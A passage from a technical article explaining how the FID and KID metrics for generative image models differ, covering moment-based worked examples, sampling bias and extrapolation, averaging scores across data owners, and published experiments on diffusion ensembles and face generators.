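| **FID** | **0.36** | **0.25** |
| KID, first-moment term | 0 | 0.75 |
| KID, second-moment term | 2.12 | 0.19 |
| KID, third-moment term | 0 | 2.64 |
| **KID** | **2.12** | **3.58** |

B has the better FID and A has the better KID. A's FID is the squared difference between its standard deviation and the real data's, (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The average square of A's values is 0.16, compared with 1 for the real data, and this difference contributes 3 × 0.84² = 2.12 to A's KID.

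For B, the FID is 0.5² = 0.25, but the shift changes all three moments that KID compares. The average is off by 0.5 and the average square by 0.25. The average cube is 0.5³ + 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.625, compared with 0 for the real data. The third-moment term makes up nearly three quarters of B's KID even though B is symmetric, so a large third-moment term is not in itself a sign of skewness.

Unlike FID, KID does respond to skewness. Consider a generator whose feature takes only two values, 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 with probability 0.8. The mean is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and the variance is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, the same as for the real feature, so FID is 0, a perfect score. The average cube is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 1.5, so KID is 1.5² = 2.25.

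FID and KID also differ in how they penalize too little and too much spread. If a generator returns 0 every time, its FID against the same real feature is 1 and its KID is 3. If its output has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, its FID is again 1, but its KID is 27. FID compares standard deviations, and both generators are off by 1. KID compares average squares, which are 0 and 4 for the two generators and 1 for the real feature. In this setting, KID penalizes complete collapse to a single value much less than it penalizes doubling the spread.

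KID also depends on where the features lie relative to zero. Adding 1 to the feature in the real set and in both generators' sets leaves the FIDs of A and B at 0.36 and 0.25 but raises their KIDs to 8.47 and 20.45. Inception features are never negative, so their means are above zero, and a change in spread affects the third-moment term as well as the second-moment term.

### From one feature to 2,048

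This one-feature example shows the mechanism but not the size of the effect with 2,048 features. Suppose all 2,048 features are independent Gaussians and each changes as in A or B. Both FIDs become 2,048 times as large, about 737 for A and 512 for B, while KID falls to about 0.001 for A and 0.95 for B. FID and KID still rank A and B in opposite orders, but B's KID is now about 900 times A's, up from 1.7 times with one feature.

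This happens because shrinking independent features changes few of the moments that KID averages. Of the 4.2 million products of two features, shrinking changes the average of only the 2,048 squares, while shifting every mean by 0.5 changes the average of every product. Real Inception features are correlated, so shrinking them also changes many covariances, which reduces the imbalance. The size of the reduction depends on the features, so the factor of 900 is not a prediction for real images.

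Some evidence suggests that the weakness persists in practice. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) tested whether different kernels could detect that real embeddings (the feature lists that networks produce) had been uniformly shrunk. The cubic kernel missed it in most runs, while a Gaussian kernel with an automatically chosen width detected it in every run, in all five feature spaces tested.

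### When the real images are in separate places

The arithmetic also matters when the reference images cannot be collected in one place, for instance because they are private photographs on many people's phones. Each owner can still score a generator against their own images and send only the score to a server, which averages the scores. In *Consistent Distributed Ranking of Generative Models via Kernel Distances*, Wang, Farnia and colleagues (2023) proved that averaged KID scores rank generators in the same order as KID computed on all the images together, and that the same holds for the squared MMD with any other kernel. Averaged FID scores may give a different order from FID computed on all the images.

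A small example, adapted from theirs, shows the difference. Two owners have the same number of images. A single feature has variance 1 for both, but its mean is −1 for one owner and 1 for the other. In the combined set the mean is 0 and the variance is 2, because the gap between the owners' means adds to the variance. We can then compare two generators with mean 0, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 2.

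| Score | Generator with variance 1 | Generator with variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FID, combined images | 0.17 | 0 |
| FID, average over owners | 1 | 1.17 |
| KID, combined images | 3 | 0 |
| KID, average over owners | 22 | 19 |

The generator with variance 2 matches the combined images in mean and variance, but it has the worse average FID. Neither owner's images vary that much, so the generator's extra variance raises its FID against each owner. For both generators, the average KID is exactly 19 higher than the combined KID, so averaging doesn't change their order.

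This works because each raw moment of the combined set, such as the average square of a feature, is the weighted average of the owners' moments. If the moments are the coordinates of a point, the combined set lies at the weighted centre of the owners' points, and KID is a squared straight-line distance, apart from the fixed weights on the moments. The average squared distance from a generator to the owners' points then equals its squared distance to their centre plus the average squared distance of the owners from that centre. The second term does not depend on the generator, so it cannot change the ranking.

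Covariances do not combine this way, because the covariance of the combined images also includes the differences between the owners' means. Wang and colleagues show that averaging FIDs also amounts to measuring the distance to a single centre and adding a constant, but this centre leaves out those differences and so has too little spread. As a result, the average favours generators with too little variety. They also prove that another formula for combining the owners' FIDs would not solve the problem. If the owners' means differ and there are fewer owners than features, two generators can have identical FIDs for every owner but different FIDs for the combined images.

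They tested something close to this case with faces, using a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ to make two generators that differed greatly in variety. They scored both generators against six simulated owners, each with a narrow range of generated faces. The two FIDs were within 1 point of each other for every owner, averaging 195.04 and 195.37. The FIDs against all the owners' images together were 100.49 and 190.93.

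The result for kernel distances also held in the experiments. Six ImageNet generators were scored with the cubic kernel on features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The average was about 0.8 above the combined score for each one, and both gave the same ranking. A constant offset also makes it possible to train on the average. Wang and colleagues adjusted a face generator to reduce its average kernel distance to the images of twelve simulated owners, all of which showed people with glasses. The share of generated faces with glasses rose from 20% to 27%.

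Preserving the ranking is useful only if the ranking is sensible. In a test on CIFAR-10, each of ten owners had one class of images. The test compared a diffusion model trained across the owners' data with the set of all real airplane photographs, which are individually flawless but cover only one of the ten classes.

| Score | Diffusion model | Real airplanes only |
|---|---|---|
| FID, combined images | 63.99 | 72.13 |
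| FID, average over owners | 126.05 | 119.06 |
| KID, combined images | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| KID, average over owners | 0.101 | 0.098 |

On the combined images, FID put the diffusion model ahead of the airplanes, while KID put the airplanes slightly ahead. Averaging reversed the FID ranking but not the KID ranking. When Wang and colleagues replaced KID's cubic kernel with a Gaussian one, KID also put the diffusion model ahead on the combined images, with 0.004277 against 0.004283. That difference is only about 0.1%, so the Gaussian kernel, at the width they chose, barely distinguished ten classes of generated images from a collection of airplanes.

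## How the number of images affects each score

Both scores are estimated from a finite batch of images, so two batches from the same generator get slightly different scores. KID's errors average out to zero over many batches. FID estimates are too high on average, and this bias depends on both the number of images and the generator.

### Why FID comes out too high

If both batches contain real photographs from the same collection, the true FID is zero. But the means and covariances of two different batches almost never match exactly, and the formula cannot give negative results to offset the positive ones, so the average estimate is above zero.

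The part of FID that compares means is too high because it squares the sampling errors, and the part that compares spreads is too high because it takes a square root. Suppose the true variance of a feature is 1, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimates average 1, but their square roots, 0.71 and 1.22, average 0.97 instead of 1. FID subtracts the square-root term, so underestimating it makes the score too high.

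With 2,048 features, nearly all of FID's bias comes from the covariances. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, analysed Gaussian features and a reference set with known mean and covariance. With *d* features and *n* generated images, the bias can grow in proportion to *d*²/*n*. For a perfect generator with independent features of variance 1, their formulas give a bias of about *d*/*n* from the means and *d*(*d* + 1)/(4*n*) from the covariances. With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the means add about 0.04 and the covariances about 21. The bias is much smaller with actual Inception features, about 0.6 for the ImageNet generators they tested.

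When there are many more images (*n*) than features (*d*), the variance of the FID estimate grows only in proportion to *d*/*n*. Repeated estimates can therefore be close to each other but all wrong by about the same amount.

Bińkowski and colleagues measured the bias by comparing training and test photographs from CIFAR-10, which should have a true distance close to zero. With 2,000 images, KID was essentially zero, while FID was still large. With 10,000 images, the size of the whole test set, FID was about 8.1 and still falling. An FID computed from 10,000 images is therefore not comparable with one computed from 50,000.

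### Why the bias differs between generators

Using the same number of images for every generator helps, but their FIDs can still be biased by different amounts. In a one-feature example adapted from Bińkowski and colleagues, the real feature is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One generator matches it perfectly, and another has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.9. Their true FIDs are 0 and 0.01. When we estimate each FID from 10 generated images, the estimates average 0.155 for the perfect generator and 0.140 for the other. The perfect generator's output varies more, so its sampling errors are larger and add more to its score.

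This bias towards too little variety also appears with real Inception features. In *What FID Hides*, Hao Chen compared two sets of 2,500 real images, then moved every feature in one set 10% closer to its mean. The average FID fell from 19.50 to 19.43, although the sets had become less alike.

Bińkowski and colleagues also built an example with 2,048 features. They drew the real features from independent Gaussians with mean 1 and variance 1 and replaced negative values with zero, as Inception-v3 does. Generator A's features come from the same procedure with mean 0. Generator B's Gaussians have the correct mean but are correlated and have variances of about 3.4.

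| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True FID | 1123.0 | 1114.8 |
| Average estimate, 50,000 images | 1133.7 | 1136.2 |
| Average estimate, 100,000 images | 1128.0 | 1126.4 |
| Bias, 50,000 images | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| Bias, 100,000 images | 5.0 | 11.6 |

B is closer to the real features, but A had the lower FID in all 100 trials with 50,000 images. The standard deviations were only 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so a researcher could not have told from the repeated scores that the order was wrong. With 100,000 images, the order was correct in all 100 trials.

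These FIDs are far higher than a good generator's, and the true gap is less than 1%. Chong and Forsyth (2019) give a more ordinary case in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. They trained two GANs with the same architecture and found that which one had the better FID depended on the number of images. They concluded that no comparison at a fixed number of images is reliable.

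Using equal numbers of images seems to cancel most of the bias in FID for the seven ImageNet generators that Chen and colleagues tested. The average error of ordinary FID was 3.59 with 10,000 images and 0.63 with 50,000, but its standard deviation between generators was only 0.13 and 0.03, respectively. With equal numbers of images, mainly comparisons between generators with similar scores would remain uncertain. Comparing one generator's score from 10,000 images with another's from 50,000 would introduce an error of about 3 points.

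### Why no unbiased FID estimator exists

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no formula for estimating FID from a fixed number of images is unbiased for every distribution. Their proof uses a mixture of two generators.

Suppose there is one feature, which is always 0 for the first generator and always 1 for the second. We draw each image from the second generator with probability *α*, and otherwise from the first. If an estimator uses *n* images, the probability of each sequence of zeros and ones is a product of *n* factors, each either *α* or 1 − *α*. The average estimate is therefore a polynomial in *α* of degree at most *n*.

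The mixture has mean *α* and variance *α*(1 − *α*). If the real feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the true FID is

*α*² + (1 − √(*α*(1 − *α*)))² = 1 + *α* − 2√(*α*(1 − *α*))

The true FID is not a polynomial in *α*, because the slope of the square root becomes infinite as *α* approaches zero, which cannot happen with a polynomial. The average estimate must therefore differ from the true FID for some values of *α*.

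KID avoids this problem because it has no square root. The mixture's moments change in proportion to *α*, so their squared differences from the real moments are quadratic in *α*. Pairs of different generated images are enough to estimate them without bias.

The proof leaves open whether an unbiased estimator exists for Gaussian features alone. It also does not rule out estimators with a very small bias.

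### Extrapolating to unlimited images

Chong and Forsyth reduced the bias by estimating what FID would be with unlimited generated images. For a sufficiently large number of images *N*,

average FID estimate ≈ true FID + *K*/*N*

where *K* depends on the generator. A plot of FID against 1/*N* is then nearly a straight line, and its value at 1/*N* = 0 is an estimate of the true FID. Their procedure has four steps:

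1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their Inception features.
2. Choose 15 evenly spaced sample sizes from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. Compute an FID for a random selection of each size, always against the same real statistics.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores as a function of 1/*N* and read off its value at zero.

With only two sample sizes, *N* and 2*N*, the extrapolated value is twice the score at 2*N* minus the score at *N*. For generators A and B above, this gives 2 × 1128.0 − 1133.7 = 1122.3 and 2 × 1126.4 − 1136.2 = 1116.6. Both are within 2 points of the true values and rank the generators correctly.

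The true FID of a real generator is unknown, so Chong and Forsyth tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000. The predictions closely matched the measured scores. They also replaced the random inputs to the generators with more evenly spaced ones, which made the scores slightly more consistent. For a face generator trained on FFHQ, the standard deviation of FID fell from 0.041 to 0.035.

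FID between two sets of real CIFAR-10 images is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images per set, but this relationship fails when there are too few. In Hao Chen's comparisons, FID was 1.99 with 25,000 images per set and 24.3 with 2,000, so using 12.5 times fewer images made it about 12.2 times as high. The same relationship would give 243 with 200 images, but the measured value was 121.0.

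Even with many images, the straight-line method leaves a smaller bias that depends on 1/*N*². Chen and colleagues constructed an example with 5,000 features, 100,000 images and a true FID of 5. Ordinary FID averaged 37.9, and the straight-line method gave −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance. Fitting a curve with a 1/*N*² term gave 6.9, and adding a 1/*N*³ term gave 4.8.

They also developed VALE, which fits such curves and gives more weight to the more consistent scores, and RTD, which estimates the higher-order parts of the bias from separate groups of images. The table shows the average errors for the seven ImageNet generators, measured against an RTD estimate from 300,000 images because the true FID is unknown.

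| Generated images | Ordinary FID | Straight line | VALE with a 1/*N*² term | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

RTD also had the smallest error at 50,000 images when measured against two other estimates of the true FID, so its advantage does not depend on comparing it with itself. RTD is unusable at 10,000 images. Fitting a straight line removes most of the bias at both sample sizes.

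Extrapolation changes only the number of generated images. If the reference set is a small sample of the real images of interest, errors in its mean and covariance remain. Extrapolation also cannot correct poor resizing or detect differences beyond the mean and covariance.

### Unbiased scores can still miss differences

Any single KID estimate can still be far off. Chong and Forsyth suggest that KID's relatively high variance is probably why few researchers had adopted it. For the best generator of bedroom images in Bińkowski and colleagues' experiments, KID's standard deviation was about 7% of its average, compared with about 1% for FID. Part of this difference arises because each KID estimate used only 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, while FID used 25,000 of each.

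A score can also be too insensitive to some kinds of change. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. Hao Chen measured it with permutation tests. The program mixes the two sets of images, divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the score. It repeats this many times. If the original score is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference counts as detected. This happens about 5% of the time even when the two distributions are identical.

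FID's bias does not invalidate a permutation test, because the shuffled sets are the same size as the original ones and their scores are biased too. An unbiased score can therefore have less power than a biased one.

In one experiment, Chen used artificial Gaussian data with 100 features and moved every value in one set closer to the mean. With 100 samples per set, KID's power stayed below 0.25 for every shrinkage from 5% to 25%. With 1,000 samples and a 5% shrinkage, FID's power was 0.75, while KID's was 0.083, barely above the false-alarm rate. Yet 100 samples were enough for a Gaussian-kernel test that also checks whether one set is more tightly packed than the other, which had a power of 0.993.

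KID does better with other kinds of change. Chen also took Inception features of real CIFAR-10 images, reduced them to 128 combined features, and then altered them, using 200 images per set.

| Change to one set | Power of FID | Power of KID |
|---|---|---|
| Move every feature 5% closer to its mean | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Add noise with a quarter of each feature's standard deviation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shift by 0.4 standard deviations in the direction of greatest variation | 0.67 | 0.97 |
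| Leave out two of the ten classes | 0.93 | 0.88 |

KID was better at detecting the shift, and FID was slightly better at detecting the missing classes. Both nearly always missed the small changes in spread. Finding no difference at this sample size is therefore weak evidence that two sets have the same variety.

### Telling a real disagreement from noise

When FID and KID rank two generators differently, one of the rankings may be wrong because of bias or noise. A useful check is to score two separate sets of real images against each other, with each set as large as those in the main comparison. This real-against-real baseline is roughly what a perfect generator would score.

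For example, Chen tested a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with different numbers of sampling steps, using 200 images per set.

| Images compared with real ones | FID | FID minus baseline | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated in 5 steps | 173.6 | 52.6 | 0.0789 |
| Generated in 15 steps | 138.3 | 17.3 | 0.0223 |
| Generated in 25 steps | 130.8 | 9.8 | 0.0148 |
| Other real images | 121.0 | 0 | 0.0004 |

From 5 to 25 steps, FID falls by 25% and KID by 81%. Most of this apparent disagreement about how much the extra steps help comes from FID's baseline. After subtracting the baseline, FID also falls by 81%. The subtraction is only approximate, because a generator's bias need not equal that of real images.

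A second check is to repeat the calculation with new batches of images. Chong and Forsyth did this 50 times for the FFHQ face generator, with 50,000 images each time. FID averaged 4.33 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 between two such generators could easily be chance. Repetition measures this random variation but does not reveal bias, as the example of generators A and B showed.

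During training, Bińkowski and colleagues used a formal test of this kind every 2,000 steps to check whether the generator's KID was better than 20,000 steps earlier, allowing for random variation. After three checks in a row without clear evidence of improvement, the program halved the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step.

Dufour and colleagues found that FID varies more between training runs than between batches of images from one model, so new images from the same two models are not enough to show which training method is better. Researchers can train several models with each method, using different random seeds, and check whether FID and KID disagree in most runs. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), for example, reports the mean and standard deviation of the best scores from five runs on CIFAR-10. If the disagreement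 persists across seeds and after extrapolating FID, it more likely comes from the difference in how the two scores are calculated than from sampling error.

### Why researchers use KID for small datasets

Generating more images does not help if there are too few real images. With 1,000 real photographs, the covariance matrix has no spread in at least 1,049 of its 2,048 dimensions, however varied the wider population is. A generator that had learned this population perfectly would still have a high FID against those photographs, while one that copied them could score close to zero.

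*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* found that bias dominates FID when there are too few real images, and that KID is more informative in practice. For its small datasets, it selected the version of each generator with the best KID and reported that version's FID. Having few real images does not bias KID, provided they are a random sample of the population and the generator did not train on them.

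Baselines are also easier to compute with KID. *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* (2023) compared FFHQ photographs of people from different racial groups, and used separate sets from the same group as a baseline. There were enough images to compute this baseline for KID but not for FID.

KID can still be inaccurate when there are few real images. Averaging over many subsets reduces the variation from choosing a subset, but every subset comes from the same few photographs. If those photographs are unrepresentative, the average over 100 subsets will be inaccurate too.

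## Measured disagreements on natural images and faces

FID and KID usually rank generators in the same order when the generators differ a lot. Bińkowski and colleagues scored three GANs on CelebA faces at 160×160 pixels. One was trained to minimise an MMD, and the other two, WGAN-GP and Cramér GAN, used other distances between distributions. The standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Images | FID | KID |
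|---|---|---|
| MMD GAN | 20.55 (0.25) | 0.013 (0.001) |
| WGAN-GP | 29.24 (0.22) | 0.022 (0.001) |
| Cramér GAN | 31.30 (0.17) | 0.025 (0.001) |
| Real test photographs | 2.25 (0.04) | 0.000 (0.000) |

The ranking also matches how the images look, since WGAN-GP and Cramér GAN produced unrealistic faces more often. But from the best GAN to the worst, FID rises by 52% and KID by 92%. Subtracting the real photographs' FID of 2.25 from both GANs' scores increases the FID gap only to 59%.

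The same researchers scored eight GANs on bedroom photographs. The FIDs ranged from 31.95 to 292.77, and KID ranked the GANs in the same order. The two scores also ranked eight GANs trained on CIFAR-10 in the same order, except that two with FIDs of 40.25 and 40.27 had the same KID to three decimals. Most of the gaps are many times the standard deviations, so these GANs are easy to rank. Both scores also use the same features, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Many bedrooms from the large MMD GAN and the large Cramér GAN were hard to tell from real ones by eye, although the two GANs had FIDs of 31.95 and 54.18.

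In that paper, FID and KID ranked the models differently only on handwritten digits, for which a small digit classifier replaced Inception-v3. Cramér GAN had the best FID, 3.39 against 4.21 for an MMD GAN, but a slightly worse KID, 0.006 against 0.005. The standard deviations of those KIDs were 0.005 and 0.004, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

### Combining several diffusion models

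FID and KID can more easily disagree when generators are closer in quality. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, tested whether a group of diffusion models makes better images than a single one. (The "scores" in the title are the networks' rescaled noise estimates, not FID and KID.) They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and four on FFHQ faces at 256×256 pixels. The networks in each group differed only in their random seeds.

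They combined the networks in several ways:

- **Averaged estimates:** at every sampling step, the program averages the networks' noise estimates for each pixel value. Variants use the geometric mean or the median.
- **Dominant rule:** for each pixel value, the program keeps the estimate with the largest absolute value.
- **Alternating:** a randomly chosen network makes the estimate at each step.
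- **Random network per image:** the program picks one network before sampling starts, and that network makes the whole image. The paper calls this a mixture of experts.
- **Averaged images:** each network completes its own image, and the program averages the finished pictures.

Other experiments varied the networks. One used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get 20 variants of a single CIFAR-10 model. Another trained five networks, each on a different set of eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

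All the scores come from 10,000 generated images instead of the usual 50,000, so the FIDs are too high. For the ImageNet generators in the previous section, the excess at this sample size averaged 3.59. If the excess is similar here, it accounts for most of the lowest CIFAR-10 FIDs.

The numbers in parentheses below are standard deviations across single networks, which the researchers scored separately. They scored each full combination only once, so the standard deviations show how much the networks in a group differ, not the margin of error for the combinations.

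| Training images | Combination | FID | KID | Most that the means can add to FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single networks | 4.79 (0.08) | 0.0008 (0.0001) | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Averaged estimates | 4.98 | 0.0007 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | Single variants | 5.75 (0.07) | 0.0014 (0.0001) | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | Dominant rule | 8.05 | 0.0044 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | Alternating | 8.21 | 0.0017 | 1.2 |
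| CIFAR-10, eight classes each | Single networks | 9.65 (0.92) | 0.0028 (0.0006) | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, eight classes each | Averaged estimates | 7.13 | 0.0027 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, eight classes each | Random network per image | 5.86 | 0.0008 | 0.5 |
| FFHQ | Single networks | 24.20 (5.70) | 0.015 (0.003) | 10.2 |
| FFHQ | Geometric mean | 24.32 | 0.013 | 8.9 |
| FFHQ | Dominant rule | 46.79 | 0.040 | 27.3 |
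| FFHQ | Averaged images | 58.31 | 0.04 | about 27 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's KIDs and does not appear in the paper. By the moment expansion, KID is 3/2,048 times the squared difference between the feature means, plus two terms that cannot be negative. That squared difference is also the first part of FID, so the first part can be at most KID × 2,048/3. The rest of FID must come from the covariance term, which includes most of the sampling bias. The calculation assumes that both scores used the same features and that KID used its standard kernel.

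### Averaged estimates on CIFAR-10

Averaging the noise estimates of five networks worsened FID by 0.19, more than twice the spread between single networks. It improved KID by 0.0001, which is no more than the spread in KID. The combination had a worse FID than any of the five networks alone. This is surprising because averaging made the noise estimates slightly more accurate, as the paper proves it should on average.

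Razafindralambo and colleagues suspect that averaging blurs the images. To test this, they averaged the networks' estimates for only the first third of the 1,000 steps, when the rough layout forms, and let one network finish. The FID was 4.83, close to the single networks' 4.79. This fits the idea that the harm comes later, when the networks fill in fine detail, but the differences are very small.

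Another of their results suggests that the 0.19 gap may not mean much, because gaps of this size can evidently appear in these experiments without any loss of quality. When they picked a random network for each image, the FID rose from 4.79 to 4.93. Pooling images from several generators cannot raise the true FID above the generators' average. Each generator's share of the images can keep its own optimal transport plan, which gives a mean squared distance equal to the average FID, and the pooled FID cannot exceed that distance. The rise must therefore come from sampling error, bias or some unreported difference in how the program made the images. In five further networks with a different initialisation, the same comparison gave 5.07 and 5.38.

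### The dominant rule against alternating

FID and KID disagree most sharply in the dropout experiment. The dominant rule has a slightly better FID than alternating, by 0.16, or about twice the spread. But its KID is worse, at 2.6 times that of alternating, and the gap of 0.0027 is 27 times the spread.

The means account for at most 1.2 points of alternating's FID of 8.21, so the covariances account for at least 7.0. That is more than the total FID of a single dropout variant (5.75). Alternating therefore changed the spreads of the features or the correlations between them, and KID's cubic kernel can respond weakly to such changes.

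For the dominant rule, the figures allow a larger shift in the means, up to 3.0 points. Such a shift would be plausible because keeping the largest estimate for every pixel value exaggerates the noise in every image in much the same way, and a change that all the images share moves the average features. It would also raise all three terms of KID, which would explain the high value. This is an inference, because the paper reports only total scores. Publishing the two parts of FID separately would test it.

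Something else may also have affected the alternating result. With dropout, picking a random variant for each image gave an FID of 7.47 and a KID of 0.0016, both worse than the single variants' averages of 5.75 and 0.0014. Pooling alone should not raise either score, so the runs with random selection probably differed from the single runs in some way that the paper does not describe. The pair is still a good example of image sets with similar FIDs and very different KIDs, but it is weak evidence about alternating as a method.

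### Networks that each lack two classes

In the experiment with eight classes per network, each of the ten classes was missing from exactly one of the five networks. Picking a random network for each image makes the ten classes about equally common, because each class makes up about an eighth of the output of four of the five networks, and 4/5 × 1/8 = 1/10.

Pooling the images lowered KID from 0.0028 for the single networks to 0.0008, the same as for networks trained on all ten classes. FID fell from 9.65 to 5.86 but stayed 1.07 above the 4.79 of the fully trained networks, a gap 13 times their spread. A researcher would therefore judge the pooled images to be as good as those of a fully trained network by KID, but worse by FID.

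As in the example of photographs on many people's phones, the average KID of the separate networks equals the KID of their pooled output plus their average squared distance from their common centre. Differences between the networks therefore accounted for about 0.0020 of the original KID of 0.0028, and pooling removed that part.

The remaining gap in FID is harder to explain. At least half of the extra 1.07 comes from the covariances, since the means can contribute at most 0.5 in total. Each network may have learned the variation within its classes slightly less well because it had 40,000 training photographs instead of 50,000, but the paper does not test this.

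Averaging the estimates of the same five networks had almost the opposite effect. FID improved by 2.5, nearly three times the spread, while KID barely changed. The paper suggests that averaging favours images that all the networks find plausible and loses images that only some of them can make. This could explain why averaging did worse than random choice on both scores, but not why it improved only FID.

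### The same methods on faces

On FFHQ, the single networks vary so much that most comparisons are inconclusive. The geometric mean of the estimates has a slightly worse FID than the single networks and a slightly better KID. Both gaps are smaller than the spread (0.12 against 5.70 for FID, 0.002 against 0.003 for KID), so they are not evidence of a real disagreement between the metrics.

The dominant rule and averaged images are clearly worse than the single networks on both scores. Their FIDs are about four and six spreads higher, respectively, and both KIDs are about eight spreads higher. The dominant rule's FID is 11.5 points, or two spreads, lower than that of averaged images, but their printed KIDs are equal. The paper rounds the KID for averaged images to two decimals, so we can't tell which method has the lower KID. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.045.

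Averaging finished faces should cancel the details in which they differ, making the results softer and more alike. This would reduce the spread of the features and could raise FID more than KID, though this is also an inference. The effect was much larger when the sampler added fresh noise along the way, with an FID of 144.89 and a KID of 0.13, perhaps because the faces being averaged were then less alike.

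Picking one of four networks at random for each face gave the best scores, with an FID of 20.36 and a KID of 0.011, compared with 21.7 and 0.012 for the best single network. Pooling the faces evened out errors that differed from one network to another. Each face still came from one of the same four networks, so the better scores do not mean that the faces looked better.

The paper includes little description of how the images look. It mentions the suspected blur and describes the results of averaging networks trained on completely separate CIFAR-10 classes as "extremely noisy". Both scores were worse for those results than for the single networks, with FID rising from 65.42 to 90.16 and KID from 0.037 to 0.072. The paper does not describe the images from the dominant rule, alternating or averaging finished faces, so the cases where FID and KID conflict do not show which score is closer to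 human judgement.

### Changing one property at a time

Directly altering the features of real images makes the causes easier to separate. Chen applied mild and severe versions of eight changes to CIFAR-10 features, and counted how often each score was at least as bad for the severe version as for the mild one. Each change had 100 pairs, so a score unaffected by the change would get about 50 right.

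| Change to the features | FID, correct out of 100 | KID, correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the means | 98 | 100 |
| Too little spread | 27 | 64 |
| Different linear correlations | 100 | 100 |
| Different nonlinear relationships | 45 | 61 |
| Different skewness | 50 | 61 |
| Different kurtosis | 52 | 48 |
| Two clusters instead of one | 55 | 59 |
| Values outside the range of real images | 100 | 100 |

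Chen restored the original mean and covariance after each change to nonlinear relationships, skewness, kurtosis or clusters, so FID could do no better than chance on these changes. KID compares third moments and should have had an advantage on skewness, but it was right only 61 times. The large effect of skewness in the earlier one-feature example did not appear with 128 combined features and 200 images per set.

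When sets differed in how much their spread had shrunk, FID did worse than chance, usually giving the more collapsed set the better score. This is the bias towards too little variety described in the previous section. It should be weaker in the ensemble experiments, which used 50 times as many generated images.

Chen's earlier CIFAR-10 results for shifts and missing classes also held on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes. KID detected a feature shift in 93% of trials and FID in 54%. When half the classes were missing, FID detected this in 94% of trials and KID in 82%.

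### A test with known probabilities

When FID and KID rank generators of ordinary photographs differently, there is no correct ranking to check them against, because nobody knows the true probability of a photograph. Betzalel and colleagues avoided this problem by using 100,000 images of 32×32 pixels from Image-GPT, a model trained on ImageNet that gives an exact probability for every image it makes. They trained six other models on 70,000 of these images and saved a copy of each model after every five passes through the data.

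They compared the copies with Image-GPT using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over Image-GPT's images, of the logarithm of the ratio of Image-GPT's probability to the copy's. It is high if the copy gives a low probability to images that Image-GPT often makes. The reverse KL divergence averages over the copy's images instead, and is high if the copy often makes images that Image-GPT would rarely make.

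The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the resulting rankings. This correlation is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Score | With KL | With reverse KL | With KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| FID from clean-fid | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| FID extrapolated to unlimited images | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
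| KID | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1 |

KID and ordinary FID ordered about 7% of the pairs differently. KID agreed better with both divergences than ordinary FID did, but no better than FID from clean-fid, the program that resizes images carefully. The two versions of FID disagreed on more than 6% of pairs despite having the same formula, while KID, whose formula is different, disagreed with clean-fid's FID on fewer than 2%.

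In this test, the software mattered more than the choice between a Fréchet distance and a kernel. The most likely reason is that KID and clean-fid's FID shared image processing or network weights, though the paper does not state which program computed KID.

The test covers only models that provide probabilities, so it includes no GANs or diffusion models. Many of the copies come from the same training run, so they are not independent. A low KL divergence does not guarantee good-looking images, as the mixture with 99% noise showed.

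### Comparing scores from different papers

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) recomputed the FIDs of published FFHQ generators at 256×256 pixels, using 50,000 real and 50,000 generated faces.

| Generator | Published FID | Recomputed FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleNAT | 2.05 | 2.11 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.19 | 2.26 |
| StyleSwin | 2.81 | 2.89 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 4.30 | 5.30 |
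| Latent diffusion model | 4.98 | 8.11 |
| Unleashing Transformers | 7.12 | 9.02 |

For StyleGAN2-ADA, the whole difference came from how the researchers shrank the real photographs from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side. They used a Lanczos filter, while the original work used a box filter, which averages each block of pixels. With the box filter, they reproduced the published score exactly. They could not explain the larger difference for the latent diffusion model, and its developers did not reply to their questions.

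Changing only the resizing filter did not reorder these six generators, but it moved one FID by a full point, about seven times the gap between StyleNAT and StyleGAN-XL. If a paper copies its FIDs from earlier publications and computes the KIDs itself, the two metrics may disagree only because the images were resized with different filters.

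## What Inception features register in a face

FID and KID use the same Inception features, so neither can register anything those features leave out. If two portraits have the same features, replacing one with the other changes neither score, even if one has normal eyes and the other has deformed ones. KID also compares third moments, but these are third moments of the same features. The problem is worst for faces, because none of ImageNet's classes is a face.

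### One step from the class scores

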